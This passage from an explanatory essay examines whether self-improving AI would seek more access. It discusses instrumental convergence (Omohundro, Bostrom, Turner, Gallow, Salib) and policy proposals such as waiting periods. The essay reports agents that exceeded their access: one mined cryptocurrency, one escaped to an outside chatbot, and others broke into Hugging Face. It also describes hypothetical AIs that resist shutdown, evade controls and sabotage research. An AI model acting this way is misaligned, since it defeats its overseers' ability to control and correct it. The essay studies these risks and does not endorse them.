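Sarma and colleagues also point out that companies do not regularly report how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. METR's report gave some of this information for Anthropic, but only once and with redactions. A government would lack the figures to apply a threshold like Anthropic's to most other companies.

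People can also slow a loop directly by withholding permission to use a new model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in November 2026. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for future laws. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security.

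A fixed wait slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. If each model takes 100 days to build and the next depends on it, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 14%. If AI cut the building time to 5 days, the same wait would make each cycle almost four times as long. Ord's runaway case requires the time per generation to fall towards zero, which the wait would prevent. In practice, the wait would slow progress less than these figures suggest, because the company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

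## Instrumental convergence and the search for more access

A waiting period or a spending limit restrains an AI only if the AI cannot get around it. An AI might also try to get around limits that do not hold back its improvement, because the access they block would be useful for something else.

The claim that self-improvement needs more access to the outside world is therefore separate from the claim that an AI with goals would act to gain more access.

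Each claim can be true without the other. Suppose a program searches for faster training code and can't find anything better without ten times as many chips. Its improvement now requires more access, but its programmers wrote it to test a list of changes and then stop, so it stops, and they decide whether to buy the chips. Now suppose an agent's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and its code is already as good as it can be. It could find more primes with more computers, so it has a reason to take over other people's, even though it can't improve itself any further.

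### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to develop the claim about what AI systems would want in detail. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because almost any sufficiently advanced system would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. One is a drive to self-improve. In the published version of the paper, Omohundro (2008) explains that the changes a system makes to its own software or hardware last, so a good change helps it reach its goals for the rest of its existence.

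A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play when it is off, so it would try to stop anyone from switching it off. It would also try to make its algorithms more efficient. It would break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, because space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, including chess.

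Omohundro doubted that programmers could stop such a system from improving itself. If they denied it access to its own machine code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change only that layer. His argument assumes that a workaround exists and that the system is clever enough to find it. A system on a well-sealed computer might have strong reasons to get out but be unable to.

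*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would help an agent reach its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Few people have an urge to fill out a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want.

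He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on a beach could be as intelligent as one that wants to cure diseases, and the same computers would help both. But the convergence thesis describes what is likely for many agents, so it allows exceptions. For example, an agent whose goal is to use as little electricity as possible has a reason not to acquire a data centre.

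### How intelligence and resources serve each other

Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition as separate intermediate goals. Cognitive enhancement means becoming better at reasoning, so it includes self-improvement. Resource acquisition means obtaining things such as computers, energy and money.

Self-improvement and acquiring computers can each help an agent do the other. With more computers, an agent can run more experiments on its successor. A more intelligent successor may then earn more money or find weaknesses in more networks, which would let it obtain more computers. This cycle could repeat many times. An agent could also pursue either goal alone. The agent that looks for prime numbers takes computers without becoming more intelligent. The Darwin Gödel Machine became a better programmer using only the resources its researchers had given it.

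In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that the value of cognitive enhancement depends on an agent's circumstances. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need to become more intelligent itself. He is most confident that an agent would value enhancement if it has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, since greater intelligence could then give it a decisive advantage.

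A recent paper makes the distinction part of its definitions. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how well a system picks hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with other systems that have the same knowledge and compute. Control is the set of actions that a system's permissions, tools and physical access let it carry out. An agent that obtains an administrator's password has gained control, and perhaps knowledge, but it is no more intelligent than before. Luuk combines intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C), each on a scale from 0 to 1, in a formula for how much an agent can affect the world:

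competence = I·K·C + K·C + C

If intelligence (I) and knowledge (K) are both 0.5 and control (C) is 0.2, competence is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35. Doubling the agent's intelligence raises this to only 0.40, while doubling its control raises it to 0.70. An agent that wanted to affect the world would therefore gain much more from new permissions than from self-improvement. However, this conclusion follows largely from the form of the formula, because control multiplies every term. Even an agent with complete knowledge would become only 50% more competent if its intelligence rose from zero to the maximum. Luuk offers the formula as a simple scheme that fits several plausible conditions, and does not derive it from measurements.

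Luuk's simulations suggest that approvals slow more capable agents by a larger factor. In a purely digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished its discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because it wasted little time on bad ideas and so spent a larger share of its time waiting. If a real AI were in the same position and wanted to finish sooner, it would have more reason to avoid approvals as it became more capable.

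### What the formal results prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument about resources into theorems. Its model divides the universe into regions. An agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total value. In the model, resources can include technology as well as energy and matter. Having more of them makes more actions possible and never leaves the agent worse off.

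Suppose the agent can extract resources from a region at no lasting cost. Solar panels, for instance, take energy to make but later pay it back. Let u be the most the agent can achieve in all other regions without these resources, and v what it can achieve there with them. Let Δ be the most that the state of this region could matter to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if

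v > u + Δ

For example, suppose an AI's goal is to prove theorems. It can prove 100 with its own data centre, or 130 if it also takes a nearby town's electricity. If the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the town is worth 20 theorems to the AI, its best strategy includes taking the electricity, because it gains 30 theorems and loses the equivalent of at most 20. If the difference is worth 40 theorems, the result no longer applies, and the AI may or may not leave the town alone.

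An agent that cares about a region may still change it. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent wants ones, and it can destroy a digit to get the energy to change another. It destroys nearly all the digits in a region it does not care about. In a region it does care about, it turns digits into ones and uses up most of the remaining zeros, so the original pattern is lost there too.

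Agents in the model can also trade, and will buy what they need if that gets them more than force would. An AI that could not overpower a chip maker would therefore have a reason to buy chips from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect cooperation to last only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The agent always finds the best strategy, which would take something close to omniscience, and the model does not show when a real system with limited knowledge would start to behave this way. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model cannot naturally represent an agent that makes itself more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a workaround in which resources could let an agent act more often than once every hundred turns, but they call such devices ad hoc. Their results therefore support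 a motive for acquiring resources much more strongly than they support a motive for self-improvement.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a broader result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied what share of possible goals are best served by keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different outcome. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. In 18 of them, the highest reward is behind a door, so the agent does best by staying on for three quarters of these goals. With 99 doors, the share would be 99%. More computing power usually makes more outcomes possible, so it often counts as power in the sense of having more options.

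The result treats every arrangement of the rewards equally, but developers train an AI on particular tasks, and the goals it learns may be concentrated among the few that favour switching off when the work is done. A trained system also may not follow the best policy for its goal. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions, but their extension still requires that changing the system's goals can readily redirect its behaviour towards the additional options.

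The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines an agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. He concludes that we should not give better than even odds that Sia will choose to protect her survival, enhance her own cognition or acquire resources. He does find weaker biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later.

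Turner's result and Gallow's are closer than they look. If Sia chooses once between buying chips and not buying them, and her desires for the two outcomes are random, each choice is better half the time. If buying leads to three further options and not buying leads to one, buying is best three quarters of the time, as in the room with three doors. Much of the dispute is therefore about which case real acquisitions resemble. Critics object that Gallow's models contain no action like gathering resources for later use, which is what the convergence thesis is about. But acquiring resources can also close off options, because it takes time and may provoke opposition.

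### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

An agent also has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is less likely to reach them if its future self wants something else. Bostrom considers protecting goals more fundamental than survival for software agents, which can copy themselves or move to another machine. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it.

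An AI system's wish to protect its goals can conflict with its wish to improve itself. Omohundro noticed that a self-modification that subtly changed a system's goals would ruin its future, as judged by its current goals. He expected systems to study themselves carefully for this reason and then improve themselves anyway. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that many would decide against it, because a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. If the new AI's goals differ from its maker's, it may take resources that its maker wants or destroy its maker to avoid interference.

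It may be hard for an AI to give its successor the same goals. Salib points out that what an AI learns to pursue can differ from what its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, there were more chests than keys. When the researchers later put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. A goal learned this way is spread across a model's billions of weights, and nobody knows how to find it there and copy it into another model.

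Salib gives the example of an AI that receives rewards for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor finds that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a dangerous failure.

An AI could avoid new training by making exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. However, if its goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it personally bends, each copy will want to maximise its own bending, and the copies will compete. The AI could also run the same program on faster hardware. Salib considers this fairly low-risk, but the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, and people would then be more likely to notice. So an AI that acted alone and wanted to avoid changes to its goals might prefer new hardware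 to retraining, even though hardware requires far more access.

Salib thinks that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. If it could align successors first, it would have no reason to wait. He expects recognising the danger to be easiest and aligning successors to be hardest. An AI would then know that self-improvement was dangerous before it could do it safely. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

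The economist Joshua Gans reaches a narrower conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, where he models an AI that is better off without a power-accumulating specialist it could not control. The model is set in a "jungle" economy, in which the strong can take everything from the weak and the AI starts with no power. The AI could tell the specialist to hand over the resources and then stop, but the specialist might keep itself running and continue to accumulate power if it saw any chance that it would be needed again.

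But the AI would switch on a research specialist, because it could withhold resources from a specialist with no power to seize them. In this model, an AI improves its technology through research and gets its other resources by trade, so self-improvement continues without the AI seeking more control. Salib finds it debatable that an AI could improve only through such specialists, and tries to make his case without assuming this.

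### Reasons it might go ahead

Small improvements may leave an AI's goals unchanged. A faster routine for multiplying matrices does not change what a model pursues, and most systems that improve themselves in closed environments edit only the software around a fixed model. In theory, a Gödel machine avoids Salib's problem, because it rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change serves its current goals. Real systems have no such guarantee, and small changes can add up. If each version kept 99% of its predecessor's goals, only about 37% of the original goals would remain after 100 versions.

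Competition could also make caution ineffective. Suppose 100 AIs can each build a successor, and each has an independent 1% chance of deciding to do so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Salib replies that AIs may cooperate better than people do, since they might reveal their code to one another to show what they intend, and that the first AIs able to improve themselves will be few. He suggests that they might even sabotage human research to stop people from building more capable AIs. They would need access to laboratories' data, code or hardware to do this, so these AIs would seek more access to prevent improvement.

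An AI might also be indifferent to what its successor wants. A coding agent asked to speed up a training routine will normally do so, even though the routine might one day train a rival. Anthropic's models likewise help its staff build more capable ones. This suggests that today's systems do not generally hold back in the way Salib's argument predicts for AIs that pursue goals of their own. It does not refute his argument, which is about such AIs.

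A successor poses no threat to a system whose goals end with its current task, and such a system has no reason to gather resources for the distant future. If today's AIs are like this, Salib's reason for expecting restraint does not apply to them, but much of Omohundro's reason for expecting them to seek power does not apply either. They may still take whatever helps with the current task.

### Agents that exceeded their access

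Several agents in 2025 and 2026 took computing power or network access that their tasks did not allow. A team linked to Alibaba reported that its ROME agent diverted some of its processors to mining cryptocurrency during training. The OpenAI agent whose escape preceded the September 2026 pause reached an outside chatbot. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

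None of these cases appears to have served self-improvement. Mining cryptocurrency did not make the ROME agent more capable, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, not to train a successor. These are only the cases that companies detected and disclosed, so there may be others.

The Hugging Face attack modestly supports the convergence thesis. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, said in a September interview that the agents put considerable effort into getting better internet infrastructure. They often reasoned that a general capability might help the group, without a specific plan for using it to cheat. Omohundro had predicted this kind of behaviour, in which a system gathers resources because they are useful for many purposes. But the agents did it over a few days for the sake of a test, so the case is little evidence of whether an AI would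 gather resources over years.

Instrumental convergence therefore explains why an AI might seek control, but it does not support the weakest premise of the argument for control, that improvement stalls if an AI relies on others. An AI would also have this motive only if more access served its goals, it had the foresight to recognise this, and it expected the gain to outweigh risks such as discovery. A bounded service of the kind Drexler described might improve its successors for years without such a motive, and an agent that had stopped improving might still have it.

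The two claims also imply different precautions. Withholding access would slow improvement if improvement needed it. But if an AI merely has a motive to seek access, withholding it doesn't remove the motive, so the owners also have to prevent the AI from getting access by other means.
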